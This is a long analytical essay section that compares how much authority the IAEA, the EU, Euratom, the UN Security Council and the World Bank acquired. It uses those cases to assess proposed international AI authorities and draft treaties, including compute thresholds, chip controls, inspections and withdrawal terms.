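North Korea was an early test of this arrangement. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to reconsider, and North Korea later suspended its withdrawal. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Board reported it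 again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea had tested five more by the end of 2017.

The inspectors had done their job in 1992, fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test. More knowledge would not have helped much, because the states that could have acted disagreed about what to do or feared a war.

States did use force against Iran, and the agency lost most of its access as a result. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then passed a law placing conditions on its cooperation, which the United States objected to in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board. The IAEA told Iran that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances. This may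 be legally correct, but it did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

An agreement in Cairo that September brought inspectors back to many of the undamaged facilities. Later that month, the Security Council's earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force. According to the U.S. government, they prohibit all enrichment in Iran and call for the agency to verify that it has stopped. The agency therefore had a bigger task in Iran than before but less access.

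A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were again among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA stopped all field work in Iran that month and managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, around the beginning of June. In November Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

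By 19 November the IAEA had gone almost a year and a half without access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place the agency had inspected in the previous quarter. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling," but the Board could do little except urge Iran to cooperate.

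In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) finds the same limit in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. Wasil still thinks such bodies are worth having, because governments need trustworthy facts before they can act. But he doubts they can replace the will of the major powers.

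Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about Iran, yet the country was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel appeared to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and a decision is much harder to inspect than an enrichment plant.

### Baruch's authority and the IAEA on the six tests

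| Test | Authority in the Baruch Plan | IAEA in 1957 | IAEA now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of subjects | Atomic energy, with hopes of reaching other weapons | Nuclear energy | Nuclear energy |
| Final say over its own powers | Unsettled, since it might redraw the line between safe and dangerous | No | No, though staff have more freedom in how they assess a state |
| Means of coercion | Ownership of dangerous material, and punishment without a veto | Could end its own assistance | Much the same, plus findings that other states may act on |
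| Direct power over firms and persons | Possible trials of individuals | Works through governments | Works through governments, but inspectors enter more private sites |
| No practical exit | Close to met, since seizing a plant or working without a licence would be a crime | Members can leave | Members can leave, but those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must also leave that to end their duties |
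| No outside check | Members keep their armies, and plants on their soil | Members' votes, money and armies | The same |

The IAEA has moved very little toward becoming a world state in nearly seventy years, and hardly at all toward having the final say, which matters most. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails, but this has not given it power over them. The reserve would fill only about one large reactor, so no country has to obey the agency to keep its electricity on.

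The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have come much closer to a world state than the IAEA has, but only in the field of atomic energy. Its members would still have controlled their own taxes, schools and conventional armed forces. Oppenheimer and Baruch both hoped it would expand into other fields, but it is impossible to know whether it would have.

The IAEA's mild record may also be a poor guide to an AI authority because the agency mostly checks countries that have no bombs. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept safeguards only on facilities they offer for inspection, and the strongest states support the agency partly because it restrains others. An AI authority meant to prevent dangerous frontier models could not work this way, because companies in the United States and China build most frontier models. It would have to restrain the strongest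 states from the start, as Baruch's authority would have done. It would therefore be harder to create than the IAEA, and states would hand over more power if they did create it.

### Uranium and compute

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* describes a non-proliferation regime as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies, but warns that it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. Its success would depend largely on whether an agency can count and track compute as inspectors do uranium.

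In some ways compute is easier to track. Brundage points out that the world has one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce them, but nine nuclear powers. The comparison is a little uneven, since it compares suppliers with countries that already have the weapon. Few countries enrich uranium, so nuclear supply is concentrated too. But he is probably right that an agency could find the largest data centres, which cost billions of dollars.

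Brundage expects that an agency could track the ten largest data centres or the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its research. He calls this the "last mile" problem.

Nuclear accounting also relies on the physical fact that taking 25 kilograms of uranium out of a store leaves 25 kilograms less in it. An operator counts and weighs the material at a site, and the agency compares the total with earlier records and its own measurements. Someone can copy a trained model onto a portable drive and leave the original in place, so an inspector could count every chip in a data centre correctly and still miss the theft.

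The amount that matters is also more stable for uranium than for compute. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb. Better software does not reduce that figure, whereas it does reduce the compute needed for a given AI ability.

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents and gave three examples. A public database of news, research papers and chip shipments looked highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies were moderately feasible. Full hardware inventories of data centres had low feasibility for now because they would require a central body that could compel companies to submit them.

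The last of these tools would take an AI agency further than the IAEA on the fourth test, because companies could send Krawec's inventories straight to the agency, whereas nuclear operators report through their governments. A treaty could avoid this by requiring each government to collect the reports and pass them on, but the agency would then depend on governments that might want to protect their own companies.

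Enriched uranium and computing power differ most in what people use them for. Highly enriched uranium goes into weapons, naval reactors and a few research reactors. A large data centre may serve a hospital and a bank while it trains a new model. Inspectors who only measure how much compute a training run used might learn little about the other customers. If they had to check what the chips were computing, they could see commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. An order to shut down a data centre could also stop services that have no connection to the violation, whereas other power stations can often replace the electricity lost when a reactor is shut down.

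This also weakens one of the best ideas from 1946. The consultants could limit their Authority by having it hand over electricity at the power station, because electricity is the same whoever generates it. A joint AI laboratory could likewise hand its models over to national governments. But unless governments could retrain the models, they would also be accepting the laboratory's decisions about what the models refuse to do and how they answer political questions.

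Spreading data centres among nations would also work differently from spreading atomic plants. A country that seized an atomic plant in 1946 would have needed time to make bombs, during which its rivals could have responded, whereas a country that seized a data centre with a working model inside might be able to use the model the same day. Members would therefore find it easier to resist an overbearing authority, but they would have less protection from one another.

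The need to act quickly would be the biggest obstacle to keeping an AI authority as weak as the IAEA. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he says the most dangerous work may take months. If the shorter estimates are right, a report to the Security Council would arrive too late. Baruch made the same argument against the veto when he said that the bomb "does not wait upon debate." To act quickly enough, an AI agency would need standing authority to cut off chips or shut down data centres, a power that states have never given the IAEA over nuclear plants.

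## Case histories: organisations that outgrew their first task

The IAEA stayed close to its first task, so it does little to explain why other organisations grow. Critics of an AI authority have a better example in the European Union (EU), which began with coal and steel and now makes law for 27 countries on subjects including banking and fishing. The UN Security Council and the World Bank also took on work that their founders had not planned. This section includes these three cases because the organisations grew, so they can suggest what growth requires but not how often it happens.

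### From coal and steel to the European Union

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. His text, reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, describes this as action on "one limited but decisive point" and "a first step in the federation of Europe." The narrow mandate therefore came with an openly federal aim. The governments that called for an AI institution in September 2026 announced no such aim.

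The European Coal and Steel Community started work in 1952 with six members. From the beginning, its High Authority could fine companies and charge them a levy on their production without going through governments. But when mines could not sell their coal in 1959, it asked the governments for emergency powers to set production quotas, and they refused. The Community still covered only coal and steel when its treaty expired in 2002. Europe became more united because the same six countries signed further treaties alongside the first one and gave the new organisations a common court and assembly.

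One of those treaties failed. In October 1950, during the Korean War, the French prime minister René Pleven proposed a European army that would include German units. Article 38 of the resulting treaty provided for a federal structure to control the army, according to ALCIDE's *The European Defense Community (EDC)*. A draft constitution followed, with an elected chamber, a senate and an executive. If France had ratified the treaty, Europe would have had a common army within a few years of pooling its coal.

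Four of the six members had already approved the treaty when the French National Assembly shelved it on 30 August 1954, by an unofficial count of 319 to 264 (Papers Past, *Final Vote*). The plan for a political community collapsed with the treaty (CVCE 2011). The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives several reasons for the defeat. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so a Soviet attack seemed less likely. Opponents of the army had gained seats, and Germany had negotiated away the clauses that discriminated against it. The fear that had made a common army thinkable faded before the parliaments had finished voting.

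The governments went back to economic cooperation. In 1957 they signed two treaties in Rome, one for a common market, the European Economic Community (EEC), and one for nuclear energy.

| Year | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Common authority for coal and steel | Six parliaments |
| 1954 | Common army and political community | The French assembly refused |
| 1958 | Common market and nuclear community | Six parliaments |
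| 1963–64 | Individuals can rely on Community law, which overrides national law | Judges |
| 1966 | Members keep an informal veto | Governments, outside the treaty |
| 1987 | Majority votes on most laws for the single market | Parliaments, and voters in Denmark and Ireland |
| 1993 | European Union, with a plan for a common currency | Parliaments and some voters, with Denmark refusing at first |
| 2009 | More majority voting, and an express right to leave | Parliaments, and Irish voters, who refused at first |
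| 2015 | Central bank buys government bonds on a large scale | Bank officials, with the EU court's later approval |

States added most of the new subjects by ratifying treaties. The judges added few, but they changed what happened to a government that broke a rule it had already accepted.

### What the judges added

The first of the two great rulings concerned the import duty on a chemical used in glue. Van Gend & Loos, a Dutch company, imported the chemical from Germany in 1960 and had to pay a duty of 8 percent. It argued that the duty had been 3 percent when the EEC treaty took effect, and that the treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. A Dutch tax tribunal asked the European Court of Justice (ECJ) whether a company could rely on the treaty in a national court.

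The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that it could not, because this article bound only states. If the Netherlands had broken it, another member or the European Commission, the Community's executive, could bring a case. The court's Advocate-General, who advises the judges, also thought the article bound only states.

The judges disagreed with all of them. In the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), they reasoned that a common market directly concerns the people who trade in it, and that the treaty's preamble refers to peoples as well as governments. The treaty also lets national courts refer questions to the Court, which would make little sense if nobody could use Community law in those courts. The ban on new customs duties was clear and needed no national legislation. They concluded that states had created "a new legal order,"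 though only "within limited fields," and that it gave rights to individuals. They added that people who went to court to protect their own rights would help to supervise governments.

A year later Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in an Italian electricity company that the state had nationalised, disputed an electricity bill and claimed that the nationalisation broke the EEC treaty. The Italian government replied that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law. The European Court of Justice held in *Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964) that members had accepted a "permanent limitation of their sovereign rights," so a later national law could not override the treaty. Otherwise each country's obligations would last only until its parliament passed a conflicting law. Mańko (2024), in *Costa v Enel judgment*, counts this primacy among the most fundamental parts of EU law. Yet the treaties do not contain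 the rule, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The European Court of Justice's early rulings are a strong example of judges giving an organisation power that its members had argued against, but the judges could not enforce them alone. *Revolutionizing European law*, a history of the first ruling, Van Gend en Loos, describes the new legal system as fragile because it depended on national courts to cooperate, and says its full effects came after the Single European Act of 1986. *The ‘Van Gend en Loos moment’* gives the law a larger role and argues that Europe built its political capacity through a constitutional reading of the treaties. The two accounts are compatible, because the judges made governments' commitments enforceable while governments still decided how many to make.

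Governments could have reversed the rulings by amending the treaty, but an amendment needed unanimity, so a single government that liked the rulings could block the change. The governments ratified one new treaty after another that left the rulings in place, but this may not mean that all of them consented to the rulings.

Majority voting made the rulings matter more. The Rome treaty provided for more majority voting from 1966, but the French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected and kept his ministers away from meetings for half a year. The other members then agreed to keep negotiating whenever a country said very important interests were at stake, which in practice gave every member a veto for about two decades. Once the Single European Act brought majority votes back into regular use, a government could oppose a law, lose, and have its own courts enforce that law against it. An AI authority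 with majority voting but no link to national courts would have much less power over its members.

National constitutional courts still resist the ECJ. In May 2020 Germany's court used a power it had reserved for itself to declare that the European Central Bank's bond purchases, and the ECJ ruling that approved them, went beyond EU powers. The bank supplied more documents, the German parliament said it was satisfied, and the purchases continued. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further in October 2021 and rejected the primacy of parts of EU law over the Polish constitution. That month the ECJ fined Poland €1 million a day in a related dispute about the disciplining of judges, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Neither the EU nor its members have conceded the final say, so the EU has not clearly passed that test, even after more than sixty years of favourable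 rulings.

### What the Union lacks, and what leaving costs

The EU has no army and no general power to tax. Its ordinary budget is about 1 percent of its members' national income, while the members' governments spend close to half. If a member refused to obey a judgment and was willing to lose EU money, the EU could not send police to enforce it.

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, after voters chose to leave in June 2016 by 52 to 48 percent. The ECJ had described a Community of unlimited duration in 1964, but since 2009 the EU treaty has let a member leave two years after giving notice, even without a deal. Britain's official budget forecaster expects productivity to end up about 4 percent lower than if the country had stayed, and Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods. A rich country could bear these consequences, particularly one that had kept its own currency.

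The European Central Bank has a fairly narrow mandate, mainly to keep prices stable. In June 2015 it refused to raise the limit on the emergency lending that kept Greek banks supplied with euros, and the Greek government closed the banks for three weeks. On 5 July, 61 percent of voters rejected the terms that Greece's creditors had set. About a week later the government accepted terms that were no easier, including changes to taxes and pensions.

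The bank could point to its rules, which put restrictions on lending to banks that may be insolvent, and its officials had no wish to govern Greece. But every business in the country needed euros, and Greece could not print them, although it could in principle have issued its own money again. A decision about bank lending therefore strongly influenced matters that the treaties leave to national parliaments. An AI authority that supplied models could gain the same kind of influence without breaking its rules. This makes Greece a closer precedent than anything in the history of coal or uranium.

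### Euratom's ownership of nuclear fuel

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is a useful comparison with the common market because both began on the same day with the same members and court. Euratom had stronger formal powers. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), it owns the plutonium and enriched uranium that civilian users in its territory hold. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Legal basis* adds that the agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel. Much of this resembles Bernard Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy.

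The next article of the treaty gives most of the rights of ownership to whoever properly holds the material. Holders have an "unlimited right of use and consumption," subject mainly to rules on safeguards, safety and the agency's option to buy. Material for weapons is outside the system, so France could build its bomb. These terms were a compromise. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* recounts a confrontation between France and Germany over ownership that lasted until early 1957, when the six governments limited Euratom's ownership to "special" fissile materials.

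The supply monopoly weakened in a similar way. Power companies usually negotiate their own contracts, which the agency then approves. In a 1994 decision, the European Commission praised this simplified procedure for giving users and producers "a maximum of transparency and market economy freedom." In the same decision, it rejected a complaint from a German plant operator whose fuel contract the agency had restricted, so the monopoly still has some force. But nobody has used it to gain power over anything other than nuclear fuel.

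Legal ownership is therefore a poor measure of an authority's power. A treaty could declare frontier models the common property of humanity and change very little, if companies went on running them as before. The authority would have much more power under a treaty that let companies keep ownership but required every model to run on the authority's computers.

### The Security Council as lawmaker

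The EU grew over decades, but the Security Council expanded its role within seventeen days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had already set up war-crimes courts, drawn borders and administered territories in the 1990s. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that until the attacks it tied all of these measures to particular conflicts.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373*, adopted on 28 September 2001, applied to every country and had no end date. It ordered states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the money of people involved in terrorism and deny them refuge. States had to report to a new committee within 90 days. The resolution does not define terrorism, so governments were largely free to decide whom it covered. Some of its content came from a 1999 convention that few states had ratified by then, and the Council made those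 parts binding on all states.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) required all states to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The Council's president that month, the German ambassador Gunter Pleuger, called the draft the first major step towards having the Council legislate for the other UN members. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President* (2004) records his argument that treaties and customary law take a long time and the threat was imminent. The five permanent members had worked on the text for five or six months before the rest of the Council held its first informal talks. When a journalist remarked that their vetoes would protect them from sanctions under the resolution, Pleuger agreed that this "was a problem."

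Anyone who wants AI controls quickly will be tempted by the same route. The UN Security Council could declare dangerous AI a threat to peace and order every state to follow an AI authority's rules. This would bind even states that had refused to sign the authority's treaty, without changing the treaty itself.

The Council's lawmaking has stayed modest because Resolution 1540 left each state to write and enforce its own laws and preserved the IAEA's responsibilities, and because the permanent members must agree, or at least not object. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, finds that the Council has largely refrained from legislative resolutions in the past decade and thinks that international politics has made further expansion impossible. In 2024, for example, Russia vetoed a draft on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. "Impossible" is probably too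 strong, since politics in the Council changed within days in 2001. The powers it took have also lasted. The committee that monitors Resolution 1540 was set up for two years, and the Council has since extended it until 2032.

The Council also acts against named people. In October 2001 a UN committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who lived in Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every state then had to freeze his money, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence. He eventually won in the EU's courts. The judges held that they must review every EU measure against fundamental rights, even one that carries out a Security Council resolution, and that the EU had denied him a hearing and effective judicial review (European Court of Justice, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation*, 2008).

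Kadi's victory was limited. The judges left the UN resolution untouched in international law and kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU then listed him again. The UN removed his name only in 2012, after a review by an independent ombudsperson, whose office the Security Council had created three years earlier under pressure from cases like his. The ECJ had relied on the idea that the Community has its own legal system, which it had used in the 1960s to enlarge the Community's powers and now used to restrain the UN.

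This check worked because the Council needed European officials and banks, whom European judges could overrule, to carry out its order. Suppose an AI authority put a company on a similar list and shut it out of data centres that the authority ran itself. A court in Paris could not restore the company's access, even if it struck down the French regulation implementing the listing.

### The World Bank's agenda

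The World Bank kept adding tasks after it turned from postwar reconstruction to development. In 2001 its former managing director, Jessica Einhorn, accused it of mission creep, meaning growth beyond its original tasks, and doubted that anyone could still manage it. Its work overlapped with that of UNESCO and the World Health Organization, according to an article on Global Policy Forum. In 2023 its president, Ajay Banga, prepared to add climate, food insecurity and pandemics to its mission. The New York Sun's *The World Bank's Radical New Mission* complains that he could do this without amending the bank's charter. CSIS's *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less* regards mission creep as endemic to all international institutions. That goes too far, because task-specific organisations added few policy fields in the data of Hooghe and colleagues.

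The World Bank's charter forbids it to interfere in members' political affairs, a clause meant to prevent this kind of growth, and its staff long avoided the subject of corruption for that reason. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, called corruption a cancer and treated it as an obstacle to economic development, and the Bank has worked on it ever since. The change was sensible, because stolen loans don't pay for roads, but a ban on political conditions in an AI treaty could be weakened for equally sensible reasons.

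The Bank even has the final say over what its charter means. Its executive directors decide disputes about interpretation, and members can appeal only to the Bank's own board of governors. Member governments choose the people on both boards, which limits the staff's independence. But the more important limit is that the Bank has few means of compelling governments. Ravallion (2016), in *The World Bank*, puts its lending in 2012 at about 5 percent of private capital flows to developing countries. A researcher at the Center for Global Development observes that many of its clients can now borrow elsewhere, although the charter still describes lending to countries that cannot. The Bank has considerable influence on policy, but it exerts it through reforms negotiated with governments, as Clemens and Kremer describe, and a poor country in a debt crisis has much less room to refuse these than China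 does.

### What made them grow

| Test | European Union | Euratom | Security Council | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of subjects | Very wide, though the treaties list them | Civil nuclear energy | Whatever it declares a threat to peace | Wide, within development |
| Final say over its own powers | Disputed with national courts | Same dispute | Largely, if no permanent member objects | Yes, through boards of member governments |
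| Means of coercion | Fines, withheld funds and, for euro members, bank lending | Can refuse a fuel contract | Sanctions and force, which members carry out | Can refuse a loan |
| Direct power over firms and persons | Yes | Yes, over nuclear operators | Names people, but states act against them | Very little |
| No practical exit | Not met, though leaving the euro would be harder | Not met, since Britain left | Nearly met, because states rarely leave the UN | Not met |
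| No outside check | Members' armies, taxes and courts remain | The same | Great powers and regional courts remain | Other lenders and members' money remain |

The World Bank's result on the second test shows that having the final say over its own powers makes an organisation dangerous if it can also coerce others, but is nearly harmless otherwise.

Several conditions recur in these histories, but none explains all of them. The six founders of the European Community were neighbours with similar political systems and a shared memory of two wars, and they ratified one treaty after another. Their national judges applied the rulings of a common court, and the United States, their protector, encouraged them. The Security Council had no common identity or court behind it, only great powers that were alarmed and in agreement. The World Bank had rich shareholders and a purpose broad enough to cover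 almost anything.

A strong court is probably not enough to make an organisation outgrow its first task. The Andean Community in South America copied the European Court of Justice and its main doctrines, but almost all of the Andean court's rulings have concerned patents and trademarks. The Community's members had weaker domestic institutions than European states and kept quarrelling over trade policy, so judges had fewer promises to enforce.

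A worldwide AI authority would lack most of what Europe had. The United States and China share little political identity, and neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A US treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so a series of ever larger treaties seems unlikely. However, the authority could hardly exist without the backing of both countries, and that is the one condition the Security Council needed in 2001. After a serious AI disaster, the permanent members might agree within weeks on obligations for everyone and use their vetoes to exempt themselves. A few great powers would then probably rule the other countries through the authority, while remaining able to check one another.

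The joint laboratory of friendly democracies is again more likely to grow. National judges might respect its court, the United States might support it, and its members could keep ratifying extensions, as Europe's did. It might even grow without new ratifications. Greece gave way in the summer of 2015 without ratifying anything new, because it had come to depend on euros that only the European Central Bank could supply.

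## Draft AI treaties: what powers they would create

Researchers have written founding rules for AI authorities, ranging from short sketches to a draft treaty of fifteen articles. No government has adopted any of them, but like a constitution, they cover who decides, whom the authority can command and how a member can leave. Such choices can have lasting effects. The governments that pooled their coal and steel in 1952 gave the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community power over companies from the start, which shaped what the Community could later become.

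### Certificates, licences and protocols

In their 2023 survey, Ho and colleagues divided the work among four institutions: a commission to assess the science, a governance organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a project for safety research. Only the governance organisation might monitor compliance or control inputs such as chips. They said one of its main difficulties would be keeping its scope appropriate.

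Robert Trager, a co-author of that survey, led a separate proposal the same year for jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would check whether a country's AI rules met a common standard and, if they did, certify the country rather than its companies. Other countries could refuse AI products from uncertified countries.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes enforcing such certificates by controlling access to chips. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. Governments would also control access to chips at home, so a developer that refused oversight could not get enough for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies.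 He also counts on existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free-riding, a process Ernst Haas called spillover.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a broader treaty in which states agree on goals first and add commitments later in separate protocols. Its safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a national licence that follows global standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the highest tier until adequate safeguards existed. Whoever assigns the tiers would therefore decide whether a company may keep developing a model or must leave it to the laboratory.

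The convention's suggested objective is "beneficial, safe and inclusive artificial intelligence on behalf of all humanity." Possible protocols cover military AI, the sharing of income from AI, and systems that are too good at persuading people. In Hooghe and colleagues' data, organisations with such open-ended purposes were the ones that took on new policy fields. However, states would have to agree to each protocol, and the suggested principles include infringing sovereignty as little as possible. Most growth would therefore need consent, at least at first. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the safety protocol to apply to every country eventually, so it might come to bind even countries that had refused to sign.

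Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give an EU-led organisation a much narrower mandate. It would deal only with catastrophic risks and leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, because countries disagree too much on them. Its main power would be over application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software use a model that runs on a company's computers. It would license the APIs of high-risk models and could revoke a violator's access. States could veto its basic standards but not its technical enforcement. A rapid-response unit could meet within hours.

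Bayer proposes rotating seats, rights of appeal and public comment to guard against capture by powerful states and companies. But she also suggests the organisation could later add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. The narrow mandate is partly a way to get countries to join, so a government that wants it to stay narrow should ask for a clause ruling out those branches.

### A treaty against superintelligence

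*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed draft and the strictest. It would forbid work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

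Limits on training are measured in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform, and limits on hardware are measured in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
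| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Other drafts are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them forbid training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

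**Inspections.** Members would have 120 days to move their large clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors could see all the code and data for each training run that needs approval. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list for those runs. The treaty's Coalition Technical Body could pause a run that looked dangerous. If it could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

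Countries outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. Members could also take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, whether or not they were in a member country. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on hardware. The draft makes force a last resort and rules out annexation and regime change. But a member may act on its own judgment of the evidence, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

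The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Together they could amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could only recommend changes. The head of the technical body could change the compute limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Either government could block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the council would have to approve each one. Each would still have its own inspectors at the other's approved training runs.

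**Exit.** The treaty would have no end date. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During those months it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterward. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure could restart the race, so they would hold a government to the prohibition even after it left the treaty.

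Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers a four-month notice period for withdrawal. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need to be able to respond if an outsider started to catch up. He also warns drafters against omitting exit terms, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

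*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create powers similar to those in the strict treaty but govern them very differently. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would take most decisions by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to lower the compute limit for the whole world, even against the wishes of the United States and China. Changing the main text, however, would require every member's acceptance.

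The companion draft would create the more independent authority, since no government could be sure of stopping it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have two existing governments run the authority, which also makes those two more likely to sign.

### The drafts on the six tests

| Test | Governance organisation (Ho) | Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Framework convention (CIGI) | EU-led organisation (Bayer) | Superintelligence ban (Scher) |
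|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of subjects | Safety of advanced AI | Frontier training and trade in advanced chips | Any AI issue that states add by protocol | Catastrophic risks, perhaps ethics and data later | AI training, chips and AI research |
| Final say over its own powers | Left open | Left open | States agree to protocols, and a council decides within them | States can veto standards but not enforcement | The United States and China jointly |
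| Means of coercion | Little of its own | Can cost a country its chip imports | Not worked out | Can revoke access to models | Can deny chips and halt training, while members may use force |
| Direct power over firms and persons | Little | Mostly works through governments | National licences, but a joint laboratory for riskier systems | Yes, through licences | Yes, over training runs and researchers |
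| No practical exit | Left open | Leaving could cost a country its chips | Hard if the safety protocol becomes universal | Leaving could cost access to models | Nearly met, since a leaver gives up its chips |
| No outside check | Member states remain | Chip-exporting states remain | Member states remain | Member states remain | The two leading powers check each other |

Trager's certification scheme would get much the same results as Belfield's, with less coercion if it relied on product imports alone.

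The superintelligence ban comes closest to a world state but still falls well short. Its technical body would have no army and no power to tax, and the Executive Council's members would fund it. Scher and colleagues, unlike Baruch, keep the veto over punishment, so it would be hard to punish either of the two strongest members. Most other countries would still have to accept limits that two foreign governments could change, and would lose their chips if they left.

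Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. If their forecast is right, that is a good reason to accept the treaty's powers, though it doesn't make those powers smaller. A reader who thinks superintelligence is far off or easy to control will see the powers as a large and certain drawback and doubt that the treaty has much benefit.

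### Chips as a lever over whole economies

A country that cannot buy reactor fuel can burn coal instead, but it has no substitute for the chips that its phone networks, factories and hospitals all need. Chips also have few suppliers. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

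The superintelligence treaty would extend this power beyond AI. It defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, which covers the processors in phones and laptops and many of the chips in cars. Members would need the technical body's authorisation to sell any such chips to non-members, even chips unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring AI chip production to cause little disruption, because AI chips are easy to tell apart from other kinds. That is plausible, but it does not address the clause on ordinary chips, which would let the technical body decide how much modern electronics non-members may buy.

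Members would have more protection than non-members, since the treaty presumes approval when they sell one another AI chips, but this presumption does not cover chipmaking machines. The Executive Council would decide each sale of those machines partly on the risk that the buyer might later withdraw from the treaty. It could therefore label a government that criticised it a withdrawal risk and refuse the sale.

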